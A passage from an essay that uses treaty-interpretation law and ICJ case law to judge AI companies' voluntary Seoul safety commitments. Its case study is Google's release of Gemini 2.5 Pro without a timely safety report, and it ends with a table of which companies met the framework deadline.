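Forteau separates good faith as a legal principle from good faith as a moral or political one, and the moral principle is enough to judge a company pledge. If a company publishes a safety framework while its executives tell staff to disregard it, one can call that bad faith because the company promised a working framework and its executives never tried to provide one. This judgment does not depend on whether international law recognises a duty of good faith towards nonbinding texts.

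### From states to companies

The ICJ's best-known ruling on the line between treaties and company agreements is *Anglo-Iranian Oil*. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain brought a case on behalf of the British company that had held the concession. The Court could hear the case only if Iran had broken a treaty of a certain kind. Britain argued that the 1933 concession was a contract with the company and also an agreement between the two governments, because it had settled a dispute that Britain had taken to the League of Nations. The Court rejected this argument in 1952 because Britain was not a party to the concession, which regulated only the relations between Iran and the company.

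The judgment helps test claims about the Seoul commitments. Two governments announced the text, but their sponsorship doesn't turn a company's promise into a promise between states. However, the Court was deciding whether a document was a treaty that gave it jurisdiction. It did not hold that lawyers must reason about companies' promises in an entirely different way.

Some arbitrators have treated contracts between states and companies much like treaties. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), René-Jean Dupuy applied the principle that agreements must be kept to contracts between Libya and two American oil companies. He stressed that this gave the companies a limited international capacity, not the same standing as states. The case suggests that treaty principles can apply even when one party is a company. It doesn't show that they can apply to nonbinding pledges, because the contracts were legally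 binding and referred to principles of international law.

The ILC's exclusion of private bodies from its current project also doesn't settle whether treaty rules may be applied to company pledges. Forteau proposed in 2024 to leave out agreements with private parties, along with contracts and other matters of domestic law, to limit the topic. He didn't argue that company pledges call for different reasoning. The definition the Commission provisionally adopted in 2026 is not confined to bodies that can make treaties. It covers cities, regions and government agencies, and Fife mentioned sister-city agreements as an example. According to Santalova, some members were uneasy about this because the legal implications of local authorities' agreements might be different. Oyarzábal asked for the commentary to deal with public companies too.

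At least one Seoul signatory is close to that line. The Technology Innovation Institute is part of an Abu Dhabi government research council, so it might count as a state agency under the ILC's definition, while Mistral AI clearly would not. Yet both made the same promises in the same words, and it would be odd to need unrelated methods to judge whether each had kept them.

The history of treaty law is also a reason not to treat the divide as absolute. Much of treaty law came from private law, as Hersch Lauterpacht showed in *Private Law Sources and Analogies of International Law* (1927). Lawyers still draw on private law. Fife reported that some ILC members looked to contract law for help with interpretation, since contract interpretation starts by identifying what the parties intended. A critic who applies an idea like that to a company is applying it to the kind of promisor for which lawyers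 first developed it.

### Where the differences matter

Companies lack the sovereignty and formal equality of states, which matters for any rule that exists to protect a state's freedom of action. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the ICJ would not lightly presume that a state had become bound by informal means when it could have joined the treaty in the normal way. One reason for such caution is respect for sovereignty, which doesn't apply to companies. The other, which also appears in *Frontier Dispute*, is that a promisor that could have committed formally but didn't probably doesn't want to be bound, and this holds for companies too.

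The lack of a clear counterparty causes more difficulty. Many treaty rules distribute rights among the parties, determining who must consent to an amendment, who receives notice of a withdrawal, and who may suspend performance after a serious breach. Applying these rules to the Seoul text would require inventing a counterparty.

It is better to drop these rules and ask whether their purpose can be served in another way. States must give notice of withdrawal partly so that others don't keep relying on a promise that has ended. The Seoul text provides for a similar kind of notice, since the companies said they would explain changes of approach, with reasons, in public updates.

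Directors' duties to shareholders will seldom force a company to break a safety pledge, despite the common objection that directors can't put a pledge ahead of profit. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors of British companies must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, but they must also have regard to its reputation and its effect on the community. Delaware courts mostly leave business decisions to a board that acts in good faith, on proper information and without a conflict of interest. Anthropic and, since 2025, OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the business affects. Pressure from investors may still make a company less willing to bear the cost of keeping a pledge.

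Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state can't use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, because nobody should escape a promise through arrangements they control. This reasoning applies well to a company that cites its charter, board policies or agreements with investors as an excuse for breaking a pledge. It does not apply when the company cites a statute, because a company, unlike a state, doesn't make the laws it has to obey.

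The greatest difference is that a company is subject to a government, which can forbid what the company has promised. For example, the government might classify the results of a safety test that the company had promised to report. The company would then have a much better excuse than a state that passes a law against its own treaty obligations. It should still disclose as much as it lawfully can, including the fact that the law stopped it from keeping its promise.

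Government power also raises doubts about consent. In its 2019 *Chagos* opinion, in a passage Forteau cites, the ICJ found that Britain and Mauritius could not have made an international agreement in 1965, because Mauritius was then under British authority. An AI company is much freer than a colony, and commercial or political pressure doesn't normally cancel a promise. But a company that signs a pledge at its own government's request may be thinking of regulation or public contracts, so its signature is weaker evidence of what it would have agreed to freely. This matters more for the two White House pledges, which mostly American companies joined, than for Seoul, where most companies were dealing with foreign governments.

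### Texts that companies and governments have shared

Private security provides the best precedent. In 2007 guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad, and the following year 17 states endorsed the Montreux Document, a nonbinding text on states' legal duties and good practice regarding such firms. A code of conduct for the companies followed in 2010, with 58 initial signatories. The code covers matters such as the use of force, detention and staff vetting, and it expressly creates no new legal obligations. Since 2013 an association of governments, companies and civil society groups has certified and monitored members and handled complaints.

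Many of the code's standards come from international rules for states and public officials, including UN principles on when police may use firearms. Companies accepted these standards in a nonbinding text, and outsiders now judge the companies by them. That is good evidence that both differences can be overcome at once. But the drafters chose which rules to adapt, rewrote them for private firms and provided for a body to oversee them. The Seoul text has no such body, and a critic can't create one by analogy.

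The Christchurch Call of May 2019 is closer to the AI pledges in who took part. New Zealand and France launched it after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch. It is a voluntary text against terrorist content online, with separate commitments for governments, for online companies and for both together. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and Microsoft were among its first supporters, and all four later agreed to the Seoul text.

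Both governments and companies "commit" in the Christchurch Call, and it would be strange to interpret that word by one method for New Zealand and by another for Microsoft. The separate lists of commitments show that the drafters expected different things of the two groups, but nothing suggests that they expected people to judge the groups' honesty or consistency differently. This supports interpreting both groups' promises by the same method, without implying that companies take on the duties of states.

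### Which rules to borrow

A critic can decide whether to apply a treaty rule to a company's pledge by looking at the rule's purpose. The critic may use the rule if its purpose makes sense for anyone who gives a serious promise, but should leave it out if that purpose depends on the promisor being a state or the promise being legally binding. Some rules have both kinds of purpose, and the critic should then apply only the part that makes sense for any serious promise.

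| Rule for states | Why it exists | Use for a company pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A party must perform a treaty in good faith | People should try honestly to keep their promises | Keep as a standard of conduct, not as a legal duty |
| Read the words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose | Readers need a common way to settle what a text means | Keep |
| Internal law is no excuse | Nobody should escape a promise through their own arrangements | Keep for charters, policies and investor agreements, but not for laws that the company must obey |
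| Amendment requires the parties' agreement | Each party has rights under the treaty | Drop where there is no counterparty, but expect public notice and reasons |
| UN members must register treaties with the UN | Governments wanted to discourage secret treaties | Drop |
| A state must make reparation for a breach | It has broken a legal obligation | Drop |

The Seoul deadline is a simple test case. If one of the original companies published its safety framework late, a critic can fairly say that it did not do what it had promised. The company may correctly reply that the pledge was not legally binding. That would defeat a demand for reparation, but it does not answer the criticism. Nor can the company blame an internal approval process, since it controls that process. A court order against publication would be a good answer. The critic would go too far, however, in claiming that the company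 needed the other signatories' consent to publish late. That claim depends on a rule about the rights of treaty parties, and nothing in the Seoul text gives the other companies such a right.

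## Reading the words in good faith and in light of their purpose

A missed deadline is easy to judge, but most disputes about the Seoul commitments concern vaguer words. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report, people argued about whether it had "deployed" the model. States have similar arguments about treaties, and two articles of the Vienna Convention explain how to interpret the disputed words. Critics can apply the same method to a company's pledge.

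### Articles 31 and 32 as a working method

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith (Article 26) and to interpret it in good faith (Article 31). Without the second duty, a state could twist the treaty's words and then carry out the distorted version in good faith.

Article 31 starts from the "ordinary meaning" of the terms, roughly what a competent reader would take them to mean. Many words have several ordinary meanings, so the reader also looks at the context. According to *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* (2017), context includes the whole text, with its preamble and annexes, and certain agreements the parties made alongside it. The reader then considers the object and purpose, which is what the parties wanted the agreement as a whole to achieve. The title, the preamble and the overall design are usually the best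 evidence of that. The reader also considers the parties' later conduct, which can confirm or shift a meaning.

The ILC intended readers to consider ordinary meaning, context and purpose together. The three are listed in a convenient order, but a reader who finds a clear dictionary meaning still has to check it against the rest of the text.

Sometimes the parties use a word in a technical sense. The commentary edited by Dörr and Schmalenbach, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012), covers this under paragraph 4 of Article 31, which gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. Whoever relies on a special meaning has to prove it. In a 1933 case before the ICJ's predecessor, Norway argued that "Greenland" in various documents meant only the colonised part of the west coast. The judges took the word to mean the whole island, as it does on a map, and held that Norway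 had to show otherwise, which it failed to do.

Article 32 covers supplementary evidence, mainly the drafting history (preparatory work, or *travaux préparatoires*) and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty. A reader may always use this evidence to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

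Lawyers disagree about how strict that limit is. In *The Travaux of Travaux*, Mortenson disputes the common view that the Convention gives drafting history a rigidly minor role. The ILC accepted that whether a text is clear "is in some degree subjective", in a passage quoted in *Article 32 Supplementary means of interpretation*. A lawyer who wants to use the drafting history can therefore usually find some ambiguity to justify it.

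The method narrows disagreement but does not guarantee a single answer. The ILC once described interpretation as "to some extent an art, not an exact science". Zarbiyev (2018) points out that the qualifiers matter. These qualifiers suggest that one can say something general about how to interpret a text, even if nobody can fully predict the result.

### Costa Rica's right to use the river

The ICJ applied this method to a four-word phrase in *Navigational and Related Rights* (*Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, 2009). An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation on part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which covered cargo but not passengers. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce", which could include carrying tourists. The Court applied Articles 31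 and 32 as customary law, even though Nicaragua had never joined the Convention and the treaty predated it by more than a century.

"Objetos" can mean either articles or purposes. The next words in the sentence were "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", which make sense after "commerce" but had nothing intelligible to refer to in Nicaragua's translation. The Court also noticed that another article of the treaty used "objetos" in a way that could only mean purposes.

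The Court then looked outside the treaty. An earlier peace treaty, which the two countries signed in 1857 but never ratified, used "artículos de comercio" for goods. The drafters changed the word within months, so they presumably meant something different by the new one. In 1887 both governments also submitted English translations to an arbitrator, and both wrote "for the purposes of commerce". The Court conceded that the translations were not conclusive on their own, because both sides could have made the same mistake.

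The remaining dispute was over "commerce", which Costa Rica wanted to cover almost any dealings between people, including visits by officials who provided health care and schooling along the bank. The Court replied that this reading would include virtually all navigation, so there would have been little point in writing "for the purposes of commerce". Under this principle, which lawyers call effective interpretation, a reader should assume that the drafters included each clause for a reason and avoid a reading that leaves any clause without effect.

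Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant only trade in goods and that people had understood the word that way in 1858. The Court rejected this argument too, because the parties had used a generic term in a treaty with no end date and had presumably expected its meaning to evolve. Boats that carried paying tourists were engaged in commerce by modern standards, so Costa Rica's right covered them.

### The limits of purpose

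The 1858 treaty was meant to settle a territorial dispute permanently, and the Court relied on this when it decided that the meaning of "commerce" could evolve. But the text allowed both meanings of the word. A reader can use purpose to choose between meanings that the words allow, but not to add a promise that the words leave out.

The ICJ declined to let a treaty's purpose override its text in its 1950 opinion on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The treaties sent certain disputes to three-member commissions. Each side would appoint one member, and if they couldn't agree on the third, the UN Secretary-General would choose. The three governments refused to appoint anyone, which blocked the procedure. The Court was asked whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway. This would have served the clause's purpose, but the text allowed it only after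 both sides had appointed their own members. The Court answered no, because its job was to interpret the treaties, not to revise them.

The same restraint applies to the Seoul commitments. In paragraph VIII, the companies promise only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. Reading this in light of the commitments' stated aim of "safe and trustworthy AI" does not turn it into a promise to hire an auditor, even though independent audits would arguably serve that aim.

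### When to read a promise narrowly

Nicaragua also argued that the ICJ should interpret Costa Rica's right narrowly because the right limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. The Court rejected this argument. It accepted that one shouldn't presume a limit on sovereignty, but held that once the parties have written one into a treaty, a court should read it like any other provision, without starting from either a narrow or a broad reading.

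Not every judge fully accepted this. Guillaume favoured a restrictive interpretation of the limits on Nicaragua's sovereignty (*Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*). Skotnikov agreed that such a reading should not be automatic, but thought the older *Wimbledon* decision still called for it in some circumstances (*Separate opinion of Judge Skotnikov*).

The rule for unilateral declarations is different. Under Guiding Principle 7 (International Law Commission, 2006), doubts about the scope of a state's obligations must be resolved restrictively. The principle comes from *Nuclear Tests*, where the ICJ called for a restrictive reading of statements by which states limit their own freedom of action. The Commission's commentary urges "great circumspection", including when a declaration has no specific addressee. The reader still begins with the text, its context and the circumstances, and applies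 the narrow reading only if doubts remain.

The difference between the two rules makes sense. Reading one side's treaty obligations narrowly takes something from the other side, which may have made concessions to get it. A unilateral declaration involves no such exchange, and nobody else had a chance to ask for clearer wording.

Whether a critic treats an AI pledge as an agreement or a declaration can therefore decide a case. If a clause remains doubtful after an honest reading, the critic should choose the better interpretation if the pledge is an agreement, whichever side that favours, but has to choose the narrower one if it is a declaration, which will usually suit the company.

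A fair objection to giving companies the benefit of Guiding Principle 7 is that it partly serves to protect state sovereignty, which companies don't have. In contract law, by contrast, courts in many countries prefer the meaning of an unclear term that is worse for the party that supplied it, because that party could have written more clearly. The same reasoning suits a safety framework that a company's own lawyers drafted and can amend whenever they like.

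Neither presumption seems right for every purpose. Accusing a company of breaking its word is serious, so the accuser should be able to show a breach even on a narrow reading of the company's framework. But a company that keeps winning arguments because its framework is vague deserves criticism for the vagueness.

### Whether readers can ignore the drafting history

The distinction between Articles 31 and 32 depends on readers being able to set drafting history aside when it isn't supposed to count. Earlier experiments had shown that people have trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence in criminal and civil cases. Shereshevsky and Noah (2017), in *Does Exposure to Preparatory Work Affect Treaty Interpretation*, tested whether the same is true of treaty interpretation. They asked students in international law courses and experts in the field to ignore preparatory work that they weren't allowed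 to use.

Shereshevsky and Noah found that exposure to the material affected how students interpreted the treaties, but found no such effect among the experts. They suggest that experts may be better at disregarding irrelevant information.

The result for experts needs more caution than the result for students, because a study can fail to find an effect that exists, especially a small one. Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *Experimenting with International Law*, saw many strengths in the study but proposed ways for later work to raise confidence in it. They separate the question of whether the exposure caused the difference within the experiment from the question of whether people would behave the same way outside it. The second question is particularly hard here because real interpreters have weeks to think, colleagues to argue with and often a client who wants a particular answer.

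Still, the finding about students is a useful warning. Most people who judge AI pledges are journalists, campaigners or members of the public, who will usually have seen ministers' speeches and press releases before they read the text. For example, someone who first heard Donelan's remark that companies "won't release" certain models might overlook the word "develop" in the written promise.

The two governments haven't published a record of the drafts and negotiations behind the Seoul commitments, so there is little drafting history to consult. The best substitutes are the earlier texts the drafters borrowed from.

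### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The company published no model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's testing and limitations. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives a timeline from the campaigners' side, and TIME covers the same events with more of Google's answers.

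| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a safety report | 0 |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini explains the missing report | 9 |
| 9 April | Google declines to answer questions about the UK AI Security Institute's role | 15 |
| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version and a short model card | 22 |
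| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages and mentions unnamed outside testers | 34 |
| 29 August | Parliamentarians publish their letter, and Google gives TIME details of outside testing | 157 |

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that Google had already run safety tests. She said the company would release such models in a limited way, gather feedback, improve them and publish a card at the production launch. But TIME reports that by the time she spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

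The first card did not satisfy critics. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", Fortune reported. A Google spokesperson told the magazine it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged on its commitments. A longer technical report followed in June.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 60 parliamentarians, a number that has since risen to 63. The letter accuses Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII. It also rejects the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The letter is slightly unfair about dates, as it says the first card came a month after the release.

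Google did not repeat the experimental argument in its reply. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK institute and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March.

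### "Deploying"

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it. In ordinary usage, deploying software means putting it into use. A model that hundreds of millions of people can open for free is in use, whatever the company calls it.

The context supports the same reading. The Seoul text divides a model's life into development and deployment, with no experimental stage in between. Paragraph I also requires companies to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which matters in practice as soon as people outside the company get access. The text's purpose, managing severe risks, does not help Google either, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from an experimental model as easily as from a finished one.

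Effective interpretation strengthens the argument. If a company could avoid "deploying" a model by calling its release experimental, the promise in paragraph IV not to deploy a model above its thresholds would be almost worthless. The company could offer that model to the whole world and still claim to have kept the promise.

Google has a reasonable argument, which would be persuasive for a test with a few hundred invited users. Releasing a model in stages is a sensible safety practice because a small first release can reveal problems that testers missed. If critics treat every trial as a full deployment, companies may skip the trial. Doshi's explanation also fits the distinction engineers often make between a trial and a production deployment.

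Google's argument is much weaker for a release to the general public. Google would also need to show that the signatories shared its technical meaning of "deployment", as Norway had to for "Greenland". The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment, which suggests that the drafters meant the word in its ordinary sense. The critics' reading is clearly better, so Google had deployed the model by early April at the latest.

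This helps the critics less than they might hope. Paragraph I requires a company to assess the risks before deployment, but not to publish the assessment by then. Google said it had tested the model before release. In its own background document, PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I.

The date of deployment does matter for outside testing. The UK institute received the model after 25 March, so its results can't have informed Google's assessment before the public release. They could have informed an assessment before deployment only if "deploying" meant a later production launch. But the pledge is only that companies "should" consider external results, "as appropriate", so releasing the model without them is still far from a clear breach.

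### "Publicly report"

The phrase "publicly report" appears in the opening part of the Seoul text, where the companies affirm their commitment to a list of "current best practices". In the full text in AGORA, they commit to report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Safety test results may be relevant to these, but the clause doesn't mention them. Nolan and TIME both describe the pledge more broadly, as covering risk assessments.

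The ordinary meaning of "report" doesn't include a date. Google also has a strong argument from context. The drafters knew how to set a deadline, since they required each company to publish its safety framework by the next summit, but they set none for reports on models. On this view, Google reported publicly when it published the card on 16 April, and it may also have reported capabilities on the first day by announcing its benchmark results.

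The critics can reply that a duty to report with no time limit would be close to useless, because a company could wait until it had replaced the model and nobody needed the information. When a contract sets no deadline, the law commonly requires performance within a reasonable time. The purpose of this clause suggests what is reasonable, since users need to know a model's limitations when they start using it. The phrase "current best practices" also refers to a standard outside the text. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 a year later.

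Earlier texts also support the critics' reading. The eight best practices in the Seoul text follow the eight headings of the 2023 White House commitments, in the same order and nearly the same words. Under the heading on public reporting, the White House text made a fuller promise, which Fortune (2025) summarises as a pledge to publish reports for all major public releases of models above a certain level of capability. If the Seoul drafters were abbreviating that promise, "publicly report" presumably meant a report for each major release.

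Google could cite *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, where the Court treated a change of wording between two treaties as deliberate, to argue that the Seoul drafters meant to drop the promise about each release. That seems unlikely, because they shortened all eight practices in the same way. Google would have a better argument that several signatories, including Naver and Mistral AI, had never made the White House commitments and may not have known the longer version, which weakens that version as evidence of what all 16 companies intended. But this argument doesn't help Google much with its own 2023 pledge, which may be a better basis for the complaint than the Seoul text.

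On a neutral reading, the critics have a slightly stronger case. Google owed the public an account of the model's limitations and unsuitable uses at about the time of the release, and 22 days was too long for a model that so many people could already use. But the clause doesn't set a fixed deadline or require Google to publish every safety test. The letter's request for "a specific timeline" for future reports is reasonable partly because the Seoul text doesn't contain one.

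This result would change if the Seoul text were treated as 16 separate declarations. Under Guiding Principle 7, a reader would then resolve the doubt about the missing deadline narrowly, and Google would have kept its promise by publishing a card at all. The result for "deploying" would stay the same, since a model open to the general public leaves no real doubt to resolve. The neutral reading suits the text better, however, because the 16 companies made the commitment jointly.

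### The letter's main charge

The letter relies mostly on paragraph VIII, the promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess risks. This clause can rule out little except saying nothing. Google declined to answer the question on 9 April, and its first card didn't mention external testing. The expanded card of 28 April mentioned outside testers but didn't name them or indicate whether any was a government body. Google did not clarify this until late August.

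Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII concerns "the process" of assessing its "models and systems" in general. A company might satisfy it by describing its usual practice once, without listing the testers of each new model. The wording allows that, so PauseAI's claim of an explicit violation is too strong. But even a general description has to let an outsider learn whether governments take part. Refusing to answer a direct question about this is hard to reconcile with good faith, and this complaint fits the wording better than the others in the letter.

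### "As appropriate" and "severe risks"

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the Seoul text, qualifying risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, government input on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential information. In ordinary English it means "where suitable", which doesn't specify who decides or by what standard. The context suggests that each company decides for itself. The text's purpose favours more outside scrutiny, but the drafters qualified that scrutiny, and ignoring the qualification would leave those words with no effect.

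In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the ICJ considered a treaty that let a state refuse legal assistance if it thought that helping would harm its essential interests. The Court held that the state still had to exercise this broad discretion in good faith. By the same reasoning, a company that never considers external testing can't claim to have found it inappropriate. If the company did consider it and had a reason connected with safety or security, no one can show from the pledge's wording that it decided wrongly.

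So the method can't settle whether Google should have waited for the UK institute's results. A critic could argue that waiting was appropriate for what Google called its most intelligent model. Google could answer that its internal tests were enough, especially if other outsiders had tested the model. Both positions fit the text, and Article 32 adds little because no drafts were published.

The ordinary meaning of "severe risks" plainly includes a model helping someone make a biological weapon and excludes a model sometimes getting a train time wrong. A company whose framework covered only minor errors like wrong train times would have broken its promise to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". But the ordinary meaning leaves many other cases uncertain, such as mass unemployment, election interference and harm to vulnerable users. Paragraph II adds that unmitigated severe risks become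 "intolerable" at some threshold, and leaves each company to set out where that is.

The reasoning about "commerce" applies here, since "severe risks" is also a generic term in a text with no end date. Its meaning can expand as models become capable of new kinds of harm, and the text includes an acknowledgement that the science is evolving. The term might therefore cover a risk that nobody had thought of in 2024, but this reasoning doesn't determine how bad that risk has to be to count as severe.

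In the expanded card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. An outsider might judge the same results to show a severe risk. But the Seoul text sets no threshold of its own, so the outsider could show a breach only by comparing the results with a threshold Google had already published. Without one, the outsider could argue only that Google was wrong about the danger.

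## Weighing what companies did after signing

The Seoul text leaves some questions open, such as how bad a "severe" risk has to be. Later conduct can sometimes settle them, because people who apply an agreement for years tend to show how they understand it. But people also break agreements, and from outside a breach can look much like an interpretation. Treaty lawyers have rules for telling the two apart.

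### When conduct is evidence of meaning

Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention covers two kinds of later evidence. In a subsequent agreement, all the parties deliberately agree together on how to interpret or apply the treaty, for example through an exchange of letters. Subsequent practice is what the parties do separately in applying the treaty, if it shows that they agree on what the treaty means. The International Law Commission (2018) explained both in 13 conclusions with long commentaries. The conclusions also appear in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018).

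A subsequent agreement and a subsequent practice differ mostly in how they are proved. In a 2008 dispute between Canadian cattle producers and the United States, the American government pointed to separate actions by the three members of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The arbitrators did not think these actions amounted to a subsequent agreement, but they held that the same evidence established a subsequent practice.

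In either case, the parties need a common understanding that they know about and accept. This understanding doesn't have to be legally binding, which removes one obstacle to applying the idea to company pledges.

If the parties take conflicting positions, they have no common understanding. But the International Law Commission noted that parties can apply a treaty differently without disagreeing about it, since they may all think it leaves each of them some discretion. Conduct by only some of the parties can still serve as supplementary evidence under Article 32, though it carries less weight. Clear, specific and repeated conduct counts for more than a single ambiguous act. A manifest misapplication of the treaty doesn't count at all, because practice has to be a good-faith attempt to apply it.

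A reader should also presume that the parties meant to interpret their treaty, not amend it. The Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention included an article that would have let parties modify a treaty through practice alone, but governments at the Vienna conference deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars still think practice can modify a treaty. The ICJ has left the question open and has never expressly held that practice modified a particular treaty, although it has accepted some readings that are hard to reconcile with the text.

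Silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances called for a reaction. Lawyers call such acceptance acquiescence, and the best-known example is the 1962 *Temple of Preah Vihear* case. Siam, now Thailand, received French maps in 1908 that put the temple in Cambodia. Its officials asked for more copies and did not object for decades, so the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted the border they showed.

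Courts rarely infer from a state's silence that it accepts a claim. In a paper that the Council of Europe published in 2026, Danae Azaria of University College London wrote that, for a court to do so, the claim must affect the silent state's rights, and the state must know enough to react, be able to react, and have had a reasonable time to do so. Azaria's *Inferring a ‘dispute’ from state silence* argues that under certain conditions a court may instead infer that a silent state opposes a claim.

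### Namibia and the whales

The ICJ's *Namibia* opinion of 1971 shows that settled practice can outweigh the plain wording of a treaty. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the Security Council's substantive decisions need "the concurring votes of the permanent members". On a plain reading, a permanent member that abstains has not concurred. South Africa, which was resisting UN demands to leave Namibia, argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court disagreed because the Council's presidents and permanent members had for many years consistently treated abstentions as no bar to adopting a resolution, and UN members had generally accepted this.

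Australia tried a similar argument in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention lets a state license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan relied on this for a large programme. Australia cited resolutions and guidelines of the International Whaling Commission to argue that a state could kill whales for research only if no other method would do. The Court replied that many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not show an agreement about what the convention meant. In other resolutions, which had passed by consensus, the Commission only asked states to consider whether non-lethal methods would work.

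Japan lost the case anyway, because the design of its programme did not fit its stated research aims. Japan had accepted that it should give due regard to recommendations about non-lethal methods, and the Court counted its thin analysis of those methods against it. So the resolutions had some effect even though they did not settle the convention's meaning.

*Namibia* is the weaker precedent for arguments based on AI companies' conduct. The International Law Commission thought it hard to derive a general rule from the opinion, because the Charter sets up an organisation with a continuous practice of its own. The Security Council had voted hundreds of times, on the record and in front of every state with an interest in the answer, whereas the Seoul signatories have no comparable practice.

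### Whose conduct counts

The International Law Commission's fifth conclusion excludes conduct by non-state actors from subsequent practice, but the reason for this rule supports counting the companies' conduct under the Seoul text. Practice has to come from those responsible for applying the agreement. For a treaty, those are normally the states that joined it, while for the Seoul text they are the companies. During the Commission's 2018 debate, one member suggested that the conclusions might also be relevant to treaties with non-state parties.

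Using the companies' conduct to interpret the pledge still poses a problem, because they all made the promise and gain little from each other's keeping it. States that join a treaty usually owe each other something, so a state that lets another relax a duty gives up a benefit of its own. Mistral AI, by contrast, gives up very little if Zhipu.ai never publishes a framework. If the companies' conduct alone could determine what the pledge means, they could make it meaningless by all ignoring it.

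It seems reasonable to let the companies' shared conduct make the pledge more exact or stricter without anyone else's approval, but a looser reading should need some sign that the two governments accepted it too. The governments are the best available check because they announced the text and invited the public to rely on it. Treaty law doesn't distinguish between stricter and looser readings in this way, but a treaty's parties are usually also the ones owed its promises. The companies made their pledge to others, so they can't cancel it by agreeing among themselves.

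The Commission accepts that the conduct of lower officials can count as a state's practice if it is unequivocal and the government can be expected to know of it but doesn't contradict it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report was ready. By analogy, if a product team did this habitually, it would show how the company reads its pledge only if senior managers knew and let it continue.

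Outsiders such as METR don't create practice, but they can record it. The Commission's example is the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a campaigners' project that tracks what states do under two weapons treaties. The Commission considers such work valuable but warns that the people doing it may have their own aims, so readers should check their assessments. METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, so it has a view about what a good one contains. That is no reason to distrust its lists, but a company doesn't accept METR's view of the pledge just by not disputing it. Under the UN General Assembly text, a state's silence can't be presumed to mean that it accepts an interpretation, even one from an expert body set up by the treaty itself.

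### Agreement without a meeting

States can reach a common understanding without meeting. Before the *Beagle Channel* arbitration of 1977, Chile had openly exercised authority over the disputed islands, and Argentina had known about it. The arbitrators treated Argentina's silence as some confirmation of Chile's reading of the boundary treaty, even though the two countries had not discussed it at a conference.

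Meetings do make silence easier to interpret, however. The World Trade Organization's appeals body held that silence may amount to acceptance if a member was notified of a practice or took part in a forum that discussed it. In the same case, it refused to equate "mere access to a published judgment" with acceptance, according to International Law Commission records. By that standard, a company has not accepted a rival's framework just because the rival posted it online.

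The Seoul signatories have no secretariat and no regular meeting at which one could object to another's conduct. The closest thing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its published brief on what a safety framework should contain might be evidence of what those six companies think, but the other 14 signatories had no part in it.

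Azaria's condition about rights is an even greater obstacle. A company that misses its deadline deprives the others of nothing, so they have no particular reason to complain, and several have good reasons not to comment on other companies' compliance. Their silence is therefore almost no evidence of a common understanding. The signatories may still share one, but a critic has to find it in what they actively did. The governments' silence deserves more weight because they had asked for the frameworks, though a silent ministry may just prefer to raise the matter in private.

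### Who met the deadline

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The table combines the publication record with two lists by METR. One is undated but was made before xAI replaced its draft, and the other is from December 2025.

| Record | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
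| Draft by the summit, final version in August 2025 | xAI | 1 |
| Missing from METR's earlier list, present in December 2025 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Related document that METR does not count as a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
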